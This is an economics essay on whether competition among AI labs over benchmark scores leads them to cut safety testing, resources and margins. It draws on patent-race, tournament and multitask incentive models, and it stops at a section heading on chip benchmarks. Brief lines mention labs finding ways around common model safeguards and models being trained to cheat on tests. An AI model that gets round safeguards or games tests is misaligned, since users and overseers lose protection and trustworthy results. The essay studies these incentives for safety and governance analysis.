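# Can AI labs race on benchmarks without racing to cut safety?

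## What labs race for and what they might cut

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, compete in public. A lab that releases a new model usually publishes its scores on standard tests, often beside its rivals' scores. The same labs test their models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them after release, but customers and rivals see much less of this safety work than of the scores. This competition may improve the products, lead labs to do less safety work, or both, and the outcome seems to depend a good deal on the market.

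Suppose two labs, A and B, are each a few weeks from releasing a new model. Lab A's sales staff consider its model ready because it runs, answers well and tops the published rankings. Its safety team would like another month to test whether a patient user could talk the model into helping break into a computer network, and whether the filters meant to prevent this hold up against deliberate attacks. The month would cost Lab A salaries and computing time, but the larger loss would probably be the customers who sign up with Lab B because it releases first, and then stay there. If Lab A skips the month, people outside the company may never find out, and most likely nothing bad will happen, at least not soon. Lab B's managers face the same choice about their own model.

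A month is a realistic time for safety testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests of "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyber-attacks. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The commercial worry about delay is also realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists losing market share to less cautious competitors as a risk of delaying a release for more testing.

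### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare products. The idea is older than AI and also applies to other technology, such as processors. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes benchmarking as comparing programs, models or whole computer systems, typically against a baseline, mostly on how long they take, how correct their results are, and how much computing they need for results of that quality.

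*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives two main uses for AI benchmarks. Researchers can use them to compare systems on common tasks. Benchmarks can also set direction, because once people can measure something, labs can "hill-climb" on it, repeatedly changing the model and keeping whatever raises the score. This second use gives labs a score to race on. A lab with a spare week of engineers' time can spend it on work that will show up in a score or on work that won't, and its sales department will probably prefer the first. But the definition doesn't limit benchmarks to capability, so people can write them for safety too.

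### Three ways to have a safety margin

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) describes how engineers traditionally use the term "safety margin" when analyzing nuclear plants. Nobody knows the exact temperature, pressure or other value at which damage begins, so regulators set the permitted limit some way short of where they think that point lies. The safety margin is the distance between the limit and that point.

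The European Commission's code applies the idea of a safety margin to AI. A lab that signs it promises to include a margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers failed to draw out everything it can do, or that users find a way round the safeguards.

For an AI lab, the term is useful in a slightly broader sense, meaning the testing, safeguards and reserve that the lab keeps between normal operation and harmful failure. A lab can cut any one of these without cutting the others.

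Testing time is the easiest to picture, since it is the month in Lab A's case. It includes the willingness to delay a release when a test finds a problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts the willingness to delay or abandon a system as part of responsible development, alongside the tests themselves.

A lab might also cut the resources it gives to safety research and safeguards. The Commission's code lists these as staff, money, access to information and computing power. Under the code, testing teams need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and enough engineering help to catch software bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. A lab can use the same chips to train its next model or serve paying customers, so Lab A could keep the full month in the calendar but leave the safety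 team short of machines for most of it.

The third is the reserve between normal operation and failure, which is closest to what the nuclear engineers mean. For example, a lab's tests might suggest that its model falls just short of being able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The lab can release the model as it stands, or it can decide that the result is too close and add safeguards first. This reserve depends partly on testing time and resources, since a lab that has tested little has only a rough idea of how close its model is to being dangerous.

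A reserve can also shrink without anyone deciding to shrink it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency took up the subject because plants were raising their power output, extending their working lives and burning fuel for longer. It was concerned that such changes could reduce the original margin while the plant still met every regulatory requirement, and that several changes together might reduce it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Something similar could happen to an AI model after release if its developer gives it a new tool, then further training, then more computing time for each answer. The Commission's code lists all three as possible reasons for a lab to update its safety report.

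It matters which of the three a lab has cut, because evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others. A lab that automates its tests may halve its testing time without reducing safety, while another may hire more safety researchers and still release its models with a smaller safety margin than before.

### Five features of a market

The features of market structure that matter for safety are how many rivals are selling, how close they are to one another, how the prize is split among them, what buyers can see and who pays for harm.

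- The number of rivals. The only bakery in a town can close for a week to repair its oven, while one of six bakeries on the same street would send its customers to the other five.
- How close the rivals are. A runner who leads by half a lap can stop to tie a shoelace, and a runner with someone at her shoulder cannot. Lab A's month is cheap if Lab B is a year behind and expensive if Lab B is a week behind.
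- How the market divides the prize. Forty people may apply for one job, and thirty-nine of them get nothing, whereas the taxis waiting outside a station share out the passengers and the last in line still earns a fare.
- What buyers can see of quality. A diner can taste the soup but cannot check the temperature of the kitchen refrigerator.
- Who bears the harm. When a householder hires the cheapest tree surgeon and a branch goes through the greenhouse next door, the neighbour pays for the saving.

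It is far from obvious how much of the prize an AI lab gains by being first. Askell and colleagues give the usual reasons for thinking it gains a lot. The first company can keep its methods secret, customers find it troublesome to switch, and an early leader can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. But they also note that a company that comes second can borrow from the leader's research, knows more about what customers want, and may face clearer regulation. They grant that these advantages may outweigh those of coming first, in which case a lab gains less from speed and has less reason to sacrifice safety work for it. They also doubt that an AI race must have a finishing line. If labs just keep trying to stay ahead of one another, no single release decides who gets the prize, although a small gap between labs still gives each a reason to hurry.

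It is particularly hard to tell how safe an AI system is. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer of an AI system to someone trying to judge the safety of aviation software directly, except that even specialists find it hard to explain why a neural network gave the answer it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers know what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, but that much of this information stays inside the company. Developers may not know enough either, and a lab that wrongly believes its model is safe will unintentionally spend too little on safety, even if it has no rivals.

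### Harm to the buyer and harm to everyone else

Askell and colleagues give the example of the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles that might have had a brake fault. A car that takes too long to stop can hurt pedestrians as well as the people in it. A maker with a reputation for bad brakes can expect to lose sales because owners may buy their next car elsewhere, but a pedestrian who isn't a customer has no purchase to withhold.

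Economists call the pedestrian's injury an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. A company tends to spend less on preventing these harms than would be best for society, because it pays for the prevention while others get most of the benefit.

A company can still suffer when its product harms outsiders. An injured pedestrian can sue the carmaker, a regulator can fine it, and newspapers can report the accident. These pressures look weaker for AI than for cars. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and the company that trained the model shares responsibility with the companies that built products on it and the people who used them. The damages from a very large harm could also exceed what the company or its insurer could pay, and the company has little financial reason to worry about the excess.

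The interests of customers and outsiders are sometimes directly opposed. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of sexual images made of a real person without consent. A safeguard that blocks such an image makes the product worse for the user who wants it but protects the victim, who is not a customer. Pressure to please customers therefore does nothing for the victim and may even work against the safeguard.

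A failure that harmed a large part of the population would also harm a lab's customers and probably the lab itself, so the lab has a selfish reason to prevent it. That reason may still be too weak, because the lab counts only its own share of the damage.

### Two expectations about rivalry

One expectation is that rivalry makes firms improve safety because customers value it. Askell and colleagues report that scholars of product safety generally accept this view, provided that both companies and customers have accurate information. Buyers then avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it, and a company that releases one anyway damages its reputation and may face lawsuits and tighter regulation. A lab that hopes to sell to the same businesses year after year has reason to consider these consequences. On this view, Lab B's presence is good for safety because customers can switch to it if Lab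 A's model deletes their data. Sellers may dislike this pressure even when the public benefits, as in a price war, where buyers pay less but every seller would prefer that all of them had kept prices high.

The opposite expectation is that rivalry makes firms skimp on what customers cannot see. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) says that competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research and rush dangerous capabilities to outdo one another. People usually have in mind a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers safety because its rivals might, leaving all of them worse off. Suppose Lab A drops its month of testing. It now expects to release before Lab B, so Lab B drops its month too. Both release a month early, in the same order as they would have anyway, but with less testing. Askell and colleagues and, following them, *The AI Risk Spectrum*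 (2025) stress that the labs keep roughly the positions they had and end up with less safety than they themselves would have preferred.

Labs can end up cutting safety without bad intentions. Askell and colleagues, who all then worked at the AI lab OpenAI, believed that many AI companies would like their risks to be closer to what is best for society. But no lab can get there alone without the risk of falling behind.

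A race to the bottom is a separate problem from externality, though the two often occur together. A lab with no rivals would still have too little reason to protect outsiders, and rivalry can push labs to take even less care than they would have chosen for their own reasons. This makes it harder to say whether fewer rivals would be better. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* presents the argument that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be better than "breakneck competition", since it would give society time to understand the technology and regulate it. It also mentions some safety researchers' view that a handful of developers is easier to monitor. But the case for a monopoly requires someone to ensure that the monopolist is responsible, and Askell and colleagues note that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably lose part of its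 market incentive to develop responsibly.

The two expectations are compatible. Competition from Lab B could lead Lab A both to spend a week fixing the errors its customers complain about most and to drop a month of testing they will never hear about. People disagree about how much of safety is visible to customers. An optimist can point out that failures eventually come to light and that customers remember them. Askell and colleagues reply that waiting for failures leaves customers and the public exposed in the meantime, which is a poor arrangement if some failures could be catastrophic or irreversible.

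They also point out that drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market early but do not generally cut corners on safety, which is puzzling if a race must end at the bottom. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, industry standards and market forces together make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm their failures cause. Even if hard competition pushes these companies towards the minimum level of safety, that minimum is one that regulators and customers can mostly accept.

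## How economists modelled races for a single prize, 1979–1987

Economists modelled patent races, such as those between drug companies, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In these models, firms spend money trying to make a discovery, and the first to make it takes the prize. Economists used the models of 1979 to 1987 to study how much firms spend, and how that changes with the number of rivals and the distance between them.

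### Buying a chance of discovery

A firm that pays for research can't be sure when it will make a discovery. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled this uncertainty by having each firm buy a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if it hasn't already. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year has roughly a one per cent chance of success this week. If it fails, its chance next week is the same, and the average wait is two years. Two such firms working independently have a combined rate of 1 a year, so the first discovery comes after a year on average, and each firm is equally likely to make it.

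In Loury's model, identical firms race to make a discovery. Each firm chooses how much to spend and pays it all at the start. Only the first to make the discovery gets the prize. Loury found that adding a firm to a market that already has two or more makes each firm spend less, because each has a smaller chance of winning. The discovery still comes sooner, since more firms are looking for it.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply with the same main title, *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay as they go and stop paying when one of them makes the discovery. Adding a rival then makes each firm work harder.

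### A worked example

In a model with n firms, each firm picks a hazard rate a and pays a running cost of a²/2, so doubling the hazard rate quadruples the cost. The prize is V and the discount rate is r. A is the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, and Q is the value to one firm of being in the race.

In any short stretch of time the firm has a chance a of winning V (per unit of time), pays a²/2, and faces a chance A that someone makes the discovery, after which its place is worthless. The return on holding the place, rQ, must therefore equal aV − a²/2 − AQ. Rearranging gives

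Q = (aV − a²/2) / (r + A).

The firm picks the a that makes Q largest, taking its rivals' rates as given. A little more speed brings a little more chance of winning V, but a win also ends the race and with it a place worth Q, so the net gain is V − Q. The firm speeds up until this gain equals the extra cost, which for a bill of a²/2 is simply a. The equilibrium condition is

a = V − Q,

a special case of the one that Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives for costs in general. Now set V = 1 and r = 0.1, and let all the firms choose the same rate, so that A = na. The condition becomes (n − 0.5)a² − (n − 1.1)a − 0.1 = 0, and solving it gives the competitive rates below.

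| Number of firms | Rate each firm picks | Rate that maximises joint profit | Average wait when firms compete | Average wait at the joint-profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The firms' joint profit would be highest if each followed a = V − nQ instead, because one firm's discovery ends the race for all n of them. A competing firm counts only the loss of its own place in the race and ignores the (n − 1)Q that its rivals lose. This omission explains the whole gap between 0.70 and 0.27. Part of a firm's gain from extra speed comes from taking a prize that a rival would otherwise have won, and that transfer adds nothing to their joint profit.

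The gap opens as each firm responds to the other. Two firms start at 0.27, where a place in the race is worth about 0.36 to each. If one firm changes its choice alone, its best choice is about 0.57, which raises the value of its own place to 0.43 and cuts its rival's to 0.25. The rival's best response is 0.67. The firms keep adjusting until both are at about 0.70 and each place is worth 0.30. Both are then worse off than when they started, and each still has an even chance of winning, much as Labs A and B both dropped their month of testing and released in the same order as before.

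The public may still gain from the race if the discovery is worth more to it than the prize is to the winner, because the discovery now arrives after 0.7 units of time on average rather than 1.9. Loury concluded that too many firms enter and that they spend more than is best for society, but he assumed that the prize equals the invention's full value to society. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) concluded more cautiously that competition in research increases innovation, *possibly* beyond the social optimum. They also found that a market may produce research that is too fast and takes too few risks, where "risk" means the chance that a research project fails, not danger to anybody.

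### Why the timing of costs matters

The condition a = V − Q also explains why Lee and Wilde's firms speed up when a rival arrives. The rival makes a place in the race worth less, so a firm gives up less by ending the race. The firm also expects to pay its running costs for a shorter time. Neither effect is present in Loury's version, because the firm commits all its money at the start.

If the firms in the example pay a²/2 once, at the start, and the other numbers stay the same, a lone firm chooses a = 0.40, two firms choose about 0.50 each, three choose 0.46 and four choose 0.42. The first rival still makes a firm hurry, and only later rivals slow it down.

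Vickers warns against making too much of the contrast, since one model concerns a firm's total spending and the other its rate of spending. Following the economist Jennifer Reinganum, he notes that a firm's expected total spending can fall even as its rate of spending rises, because the race is shorter. This happens in the running-cost example, where a lone firm expects to spend a total of 0.18 before discounting, compared with 0.17 for each of two firms and 0.13 for each of three.

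Most real firms have both up-front and running costs. Vickers sketches a version in which a firm buys laboratories and equipment at the outset, then pays researchers until someone succeeds. In that version, another rival could make the others speed up or slow down. An AI lab with its own data centres and a large payroll probably fits this case, so these models don't settle whether a fourth or fifth lab would make the others hurry more.

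### When a small lead ends the race

In the models described so far, no firm can be ahead, because one that has searched for five years has the same chance of success tomorrow as one that started this morning. Vickers even says that models with this property are not really models of races.

One of the firms in a race may already own the market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery studied this case in 1982, in a model where firms bid for a patent as if at an auction. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, but if a challenger got the patent, the two firms would share the market and be worth 40 each. The challenger will pay up to 40. The incumbent will pay up to 60, which is what it would lose by sharing the market, so it wins the patent for 40 and may never use it. Economists call this preemption, moving early to deny a rival the advantage of being first. It works because two competitors normally earn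 less between them than one monopolist.

The result is fragile. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that it assumes firms can't sell patents to each other. If they can, a challenger who is better at developing the technology always wins the race, and preemptive patenting never occurs. Reinganum argued that uncertainty about the date of discovery could reverse the result, since an incumbent, unlike a challenger, is already earning money from the market. Vickers added the case of several patents, any one of which would let the challenger into the market. With two such patents, the incumbent in the example would have to pay 80 to protect 60.

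In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) modelled races in which one firm can be ahead of another. In their first example, a firm's hazard rate grows with the time it has spent on research, and both firms work at the same fixed pace. The prize is large enough to make it profitable for one firm to continue until it succeeds, but not for two. If one firm starts slightly earlier, perhaps by a day, the other never starts.

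If both firms kept going, the early starter would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. It would never quit after that, so the other firm, still short of that point, would be losing money and would have to drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter does better to stay out from the start, even though it might have won by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues call this "ε-preemption", where ε is the usual symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

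A follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of leapfrogging, which means overtaking the leader to become the favourite. It can do this through luck at an intermediate stage. If firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the patentable one, the firm with less experience may make it first, and the former leader may then drop out.

The other route is secrecy. In their third example, each firm takes zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm sees only the steps its rival had taken by the end of the previous period. Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3.

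- If the firms are level with one step to go, both take two steps, because when both finish in the same period the one that has gone further gets the patent. They tie, and each can expect 5 − 3 = 2. Had both taken the single step they needed, each could have expected 4, but either could then have taken two steps and won outright for a profit of 7.
- If one firm has one step to go and the other has two, neither can afford to be predictable. The follower gives up with probability 0.6 and otherwise sprints. The leader sprints with probability 0.4, to guard against it.
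- If the follower is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader finishes at the cheap pace.

A larger prize makes firms that are level work at full speed for longer, and much of that work is duplicated, but it makes no difference once one firm is two steps ahead. When firms see each other's progress sooner, a smaller lead is enough to end the race, and as the delay in seeing it approaches zero, any lead is enough.

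In these models, a small lead is decisive if the prize can't support two firms and the leader can watch its rival closely enough to stay in front. Frontier labs publish scores when they release a model but say much less about what they are training, so their race looks more like one in which rivals keep their progress secret.

### Effort when rivals are close

A lead can also matter without ending the race. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, first studied a race without luck, in which two players take turns moving towards a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if the rival did not exist. A player who values the prize more, or makes progress at lower cost, can drive out a rival who is nearer the line.

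Harris and Vickers (1987) then reintroduced chance in *Racing with Uncertainty*. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. One of the early numerical versions in Vickers's thesis is a tug-of-war, which a firm wins by getting a set number of steps ahead. When that number is large, a leader who is one step ahead works as hard as when the firms were level, while the follower works half as hard. At two steps, the leader's effort falls to a half of its level when the firms were tied and the follower's to an eighth, and at three steps they fall to an eighth and a sixty-fourth. Neither firm ever quits, because a very small effort costs almost nothing, but the leader's chance of making the next step rises from two-thirds to four-fifths to eight-ninths as its lead grows from one step to three.

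The thesis also models a race to complete three steps, which is closer to a real research project. Here are the hazard rates a firm picks when the prize is 1, the running cost is a²/2 as before, and there is no discounting.

| | Rival has 1 step left | Rival has 2 steps left | Rival has 3 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm has 1 step left | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Firm has 2 steps left | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
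| Firm has 3 steps left | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Firms that stay level raise their effort from 0.30 to 0.36 to 0.67 as they near the end. A firm with one step left and a rival one step behind wins about 80 per cent of the time. A close rival can raise a firm's effort more than being close to the end does. For example, if the rival has three steps left, a firm with one step left drops its effort to 0.17, less than the 0.31 it would choose with two steps left.

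Vickers presents this as an illustration because it depends on a particular cost function. But Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached a similar result in a two-stage race, where the leader does more research than the follower and both increase their efforts if the follower catches up. *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races* (Müller and Upmann, 2026) suggests that the research technology matters too, finding that firms preempt one another when their research efforts are substitutes but invest at the same time when those efforts complement each other strongly enough.

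### What is missing from these models

None of these models includes safety. Speed costs only money, so a firm that runs at 0.70 instead of 0.27 overspends but doesn't skip any safety tests. Reading the difference as lost safety work would also require assuming that care slows a firm down and that something bad may happen without it. Economists added those assumptions to race models only later, when they turned to AI.

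The prize is also indivisible. Vickers says he leaves aside research in which each firm's costs fall steadily with its own efforts and nobody wins or loses. In the two-firm example, dividing the prize slows both firms. If the winner gets 0.75 and the loser 0.25, each firm picks about 0.39 instead of 0.70. If they get 0.60 and 0.40, each picks about 0.24, which is slower than would be best for the two together, because each is fairly happy to let the other do the work. The difference between winning and losing, or prize gap, can therefore matter as much as the number of rivals. Economists were studying this gap at around the same time in contests that reward rank.

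Finally, these models assume that the invention is the same no matter who makes it or how quickly. In Loury's model, the prize is a constant, known flow of rewards, so a firm can't earn more by taking another month to improve the product, and customers can't punish a firm that sells it half-finished. The main reason to expect rivalry to improve safety is that customers will pay for safety. The models exclude this by assumption, so they are not evidence against it.

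## Tournaments and effort on what is not measured, 1981–1991

A tournament is a contest that rewards rank rather than absolute performance. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, used the idea to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though nobody's skills triple in a day. They suggested that the president's salary is partly a prize that makes people work harder while they are competing for it. AI labs are in a similar contest if customers and investors reward the top-ranked lab much more than the lab just below it.

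### How the prize gap sets effort

Lazear and Rosen start with two identical contestants. Each chooses an effort μ, which costs C(μ), and produces an output equal to that effort plus some luck. The contestant with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂. If P is the chance of winning, each contestant chooses the effort that maximises

P·W₁ + (1 − P)·W₂ − C(μ).

Extra effort raises the cost and it raises P. A contestant wins if the lead in effort is larger than the rival's advantage in luck, so a little more effort helps only when the two would otherwise have come out almost level. Write g for the probability density of the difference in luck. Each contestant adds effort until its extra cost equals the prize gap, W₁ − W₂, times the density at the current difference in effort. Identical contestants choose the same effort, which makes that difference zero, and the condition becomes

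C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

The left side is the marginal cost of effort, and g(0) is the density of the noise at a tie.

For example, suppose two labs measure effort in benchmark points, μ points cost μ²/2, and the luck in each lab's score has a standard deviation of 2 points. Then g(0) is about 0.14, so one more point adds about 14 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning. With a prize gap of 10, each lab chooses an effort of 1.41. If the gap doubles to 20, effort doubles to 2.82. If the gap stays at 10 and the standard deviation doubles to 4, effort halves to 0.71, because one more point is less likely to decide the result. Each lab wins half the time in all three cases, so the extra effort improves neither lab's chances.

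Effort depends only on the gap between the first and second prizes. Prizes of 110 and 100 produce the same effort as prizes of 10 and 0, although the larger prizes may attract more contestants. A growing AI market that enriched the first and second labs by the same amount would therefore give them no new reason to hurry.

A more accurate score can raise effort only up to a point. If luck hardly mattered, the smallest lead would win the whole gap between the prizes, and the contestants would keep raising their effort to beat each other until one of them was better off giving up. Lazear and Rosen found that their equilibrium exists only if luck matters enough.

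They also showed that a tournament can be as efficient as paying each worker by output, but only if employers compete for workers. An employer who sets too wide a gap makes its workers work harder than the output is worth, and loses them to an employer with a narrower gap. The gap between AI labs results from what customers and investors happen to do, since no employer sets it, and it could easily be too wide.

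Rank is often easier to observe than output, and comparing people cancels any error that affects them all, such as a supervisor's harsh marking. Similarly, if a benchmark has some badly written questions, a three-point lead over a rival on the same questions may be more informative than a score of 62 per cent.

### Contestants who are behind

*Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments* (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2001) gives one contestant an advantage, which can represent greater ability or a lead. Both contestants then reduce their effort by the same amount. In the example with a gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, each lab's effort falls from 1.41 when they are level to 0.80 when one leads by 3 points, and to 0.15 when it leads by 6. In Harris and Vickers's model, by contrast, the leader works harder than the follower. In both models, contestants work harder when they are close.

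A contestant who is behind can also take more risk. Lazear and Rosen ruled this out by assuming a fixed amount of luck. Suppose the lab that trails by 3 points can switch to an untried training method that is no better on average but less predictable, with a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 2. Its chance of winning rises from about 14 per cent to 32 per cent. The method also makes very bad results more likely, but the lab gets the same loser's prize however badly it loses.

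In several models of research races, the laggard tends to choose a different path from the leader. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the laggard is more likely than the leader to choose a riskier path to the invention. *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral 2003) gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000), the laggard takes a path that is less promising but different from the leader's, because a firm that copies the leader's method will rarely overtake it. On average the leader then pulls further ahead.

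Contestants may also gamble when neither is ahead. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let contestants choose both their effort and the spread of their results, and found that they take too much risk and make little effort. More luck lowers g(0), so both can work less while each still wins half the time. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output, but customers seem unlikely to choose the lab with the most middling score. In *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, Cabral and Anderson found a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead.

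The rule that laggards gamble has exceptions. Kräkel and Sliwka point out that when one contestant is far ahead, extra luck brings the other back into contention and makes both work harder. If the prize is large compared with the burden of effort, the laggard may therefore play safe to avoid prompting the leader to work harder. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, showed that contestants who overrate their own ability may take less risk and work harder than rational ones.

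In all these models, "risk" means the spread of a contestant's own results. Skipping a safety test is a different kind of risk, because it saves time for certain and adds a small chance of an accident, and much of the harm may fall on outsiders. A laggard may be readier to skip the test, since it has less to lose from an accident that would drive it out of the market. But that is a separate argument about who bears the harm, and it doesn't follow from the models' results on variance.

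### Getting ahead by holding others back

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, considered workers who can improve their rank by sabotaging colleagues. Lazear defined sabotage broadly as any costly action by one worker that reduces another's output. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, state that a contestant increases sabotage, like effort, until its marginal cost equals the prize gap times the resulting rise in the chance of winning. A wider gap therefore encourages both effort and sabotage. Lazear proposed narrowing the gap, which also reduces effort.

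Chowdhury and Gürtler report, for example, that when the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and committed more fouls.

An AI lab has few legal ways to damage a rival's model, but it can easily withhold help. Chowdhury and Gürtler also describe a survey of Australian employees, which found that people help one another less when their pay depends on relative performance. A lab that finds a way around the safeguards common to most models could warn its competitors, but a wide prize gap gives it a reason not to. Rank may matter even when pay doesn't depend on it. In a laboratory experiment, people who earned a fixed wage performed better when told how they ranked, but when they could also spend resources on spoiling each other's work, they made less effort.

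### Pay for one task and neglect of another

So far each contestant has had one kind of useful work to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several kinds, some of them hard to measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach what the test covers instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, improved her own rating by giving pupils the answers to a statewide test, which raised their scores without teaching them the material.

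A worker puts effort into each task until the reward for a little more only just makes up for the added burden. Economists call two tasks substitutes when more work on one makes each further hour on the other more burdensome, as happens when both draw on the same hours. Higher pay for the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one, even though the reward for the unmeasured task hasn't changed.

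An employer who wants more of the unmeasured work can reward it directly, if possible, or weaken the rewards for competing work. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. With a bonus, the builder would hurry and skimp on courtesy, advice and attention to detail. Commercial construction contracts often include such bonuses because commercial buyers can specify the quality they want and check it. In the model, if the unmeasured work is essential and competes fully with the measured work for the builder's effort, the best contract is a fixed fee. A fixed fee works only because the builder will do a reasonable amount of both without a bonus.

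Fast-food chains use strong and weak incentives side by side. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Their explanation is that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's future value and will look after it, whereas a manager on commission might run it down. An AI lab similarly owns its reputation, but it doesn't bear the losses of outsiders whom its model harms.

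### A lab with two kinds of effort

The same reasoning fits a lab that chooses capability effort c, which raises its benchmark scores, and safety effort s, which doesn't. Suppose its total cost is

c²/2 + s²/2 + kcs,

where k measures how much the two kinds of work get in each other's way. The contest pays m per unit of c. Safety pays 3 per unit of s, perhaps through customers who notice failures or a lower risk of lawsuits.

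In the tournament, the reward m equals the prize gap times the density of the noise at a tie. If one more unit of c raises the lab's chance of winning by five percentage points, m is 4 when the prize gap is 80 and 6 when it is 120. A closer rival or a more accurate benchmark would also raise m.

The lab sets each marginal cost equal to its reward, so c + ks = m and s + kc = 3. Solving the pair gives

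c = (m − 3k) / (1 − k²) and s = (3 − km) / (1 − k²),

as long as neither is negative. The table also includes a case in which safety's reward rises to 5, which replaces the 3 in both formulas.

| Contest reward m | Safety reward | k | Capability effort c | Safety effort s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.67 | 2.67 |

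With k = 0.5, the fiercer contest reduces safety effort to zero, although the reward for safety is still 3 per unit. At c = 6, the first unit of safety effort would interfere with capability work enough to add 3 to the lab's costs, as much as the reward. With k = 0, safety effort stays at 3 whatever m is. In this model, a fiercer contest therefore reduces safety effort only if the two efforts are substitutes.

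Even then, raising the reward for safety from 3 to 4 brings s back to 1.33 when m is 6. Raising it to 5 makes the lab put in more of both kinds of effort than it did under the milder contest.

Weakening the contest also helps, but less. Suppose a unit of capability is worth 6 to society and a unit of safety 5. If safety pays only 3, the best contest reward m is 5, and lowering m from 6 to 5 raises the total value after costs from 18 to 18.7. Paying safety its full 5 and leaving m at 6 gives 20.7. But someone has to observe safety work to pay for it. If they can observe only part of it, the lab has a reason to concentrate on that part, as the teachers did.

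The two rewards are separate in the example, which may be too pessimistic. A lab that wins a large market has more to lose from an accident, so a larger prize could raise the reward for safety too. The example also assumes k is fixed, but a lab can partly choose it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A lab could follow that advice by having a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on benchmark scores. Its members would have no reason to drop their own work for a better score, but they would still compete with the capability teams for chips and for time before the release.

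### When safety work helps capability

If k is negative, doing more of one kind of work makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom call such tasks complements, and find that the case for rewarding the measured task is then stronger. With k = −0.5 and a safety reward of 3, a fiercer contest that raises m from 4 to 6 increases capability effort from 7.33 to 10 and safety effort from 6.67 to 8.

Some safety work plausibly fits this description. Finding out why a model invents facts may help researchers correct errors that also lower its scores. Better methods for making a model follow instructions can make it more useful and less likely to do what its developer has forbidden. Tools that detect cheating on tests should help a lab notice when its training has rewarded the wrong thing.

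Other safety work almost certainly has a positive k. Testing before release diverts time and chips from capability work, and extra filters may block some legitimate requests along with harmful ones. So the sign of k probably differs between the parts of a safety margin, and competition is more likely to benefit research than testing time or the reserve a lab keeps before failure.

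## Processor and graphics-card makers compete on benchmarks, 1988–2026

Makers of processors and graphics cards competed on published scores long before AI labs did. Higher scores sell chips, so engineers have a reason to raise them by any means the rules allow, even if customers' own programs run no faster. How much customers gained from this competition has depended a good deal on the body that writes the benchmark, sets its rules and judges the results.

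### Rivals agree on a common test

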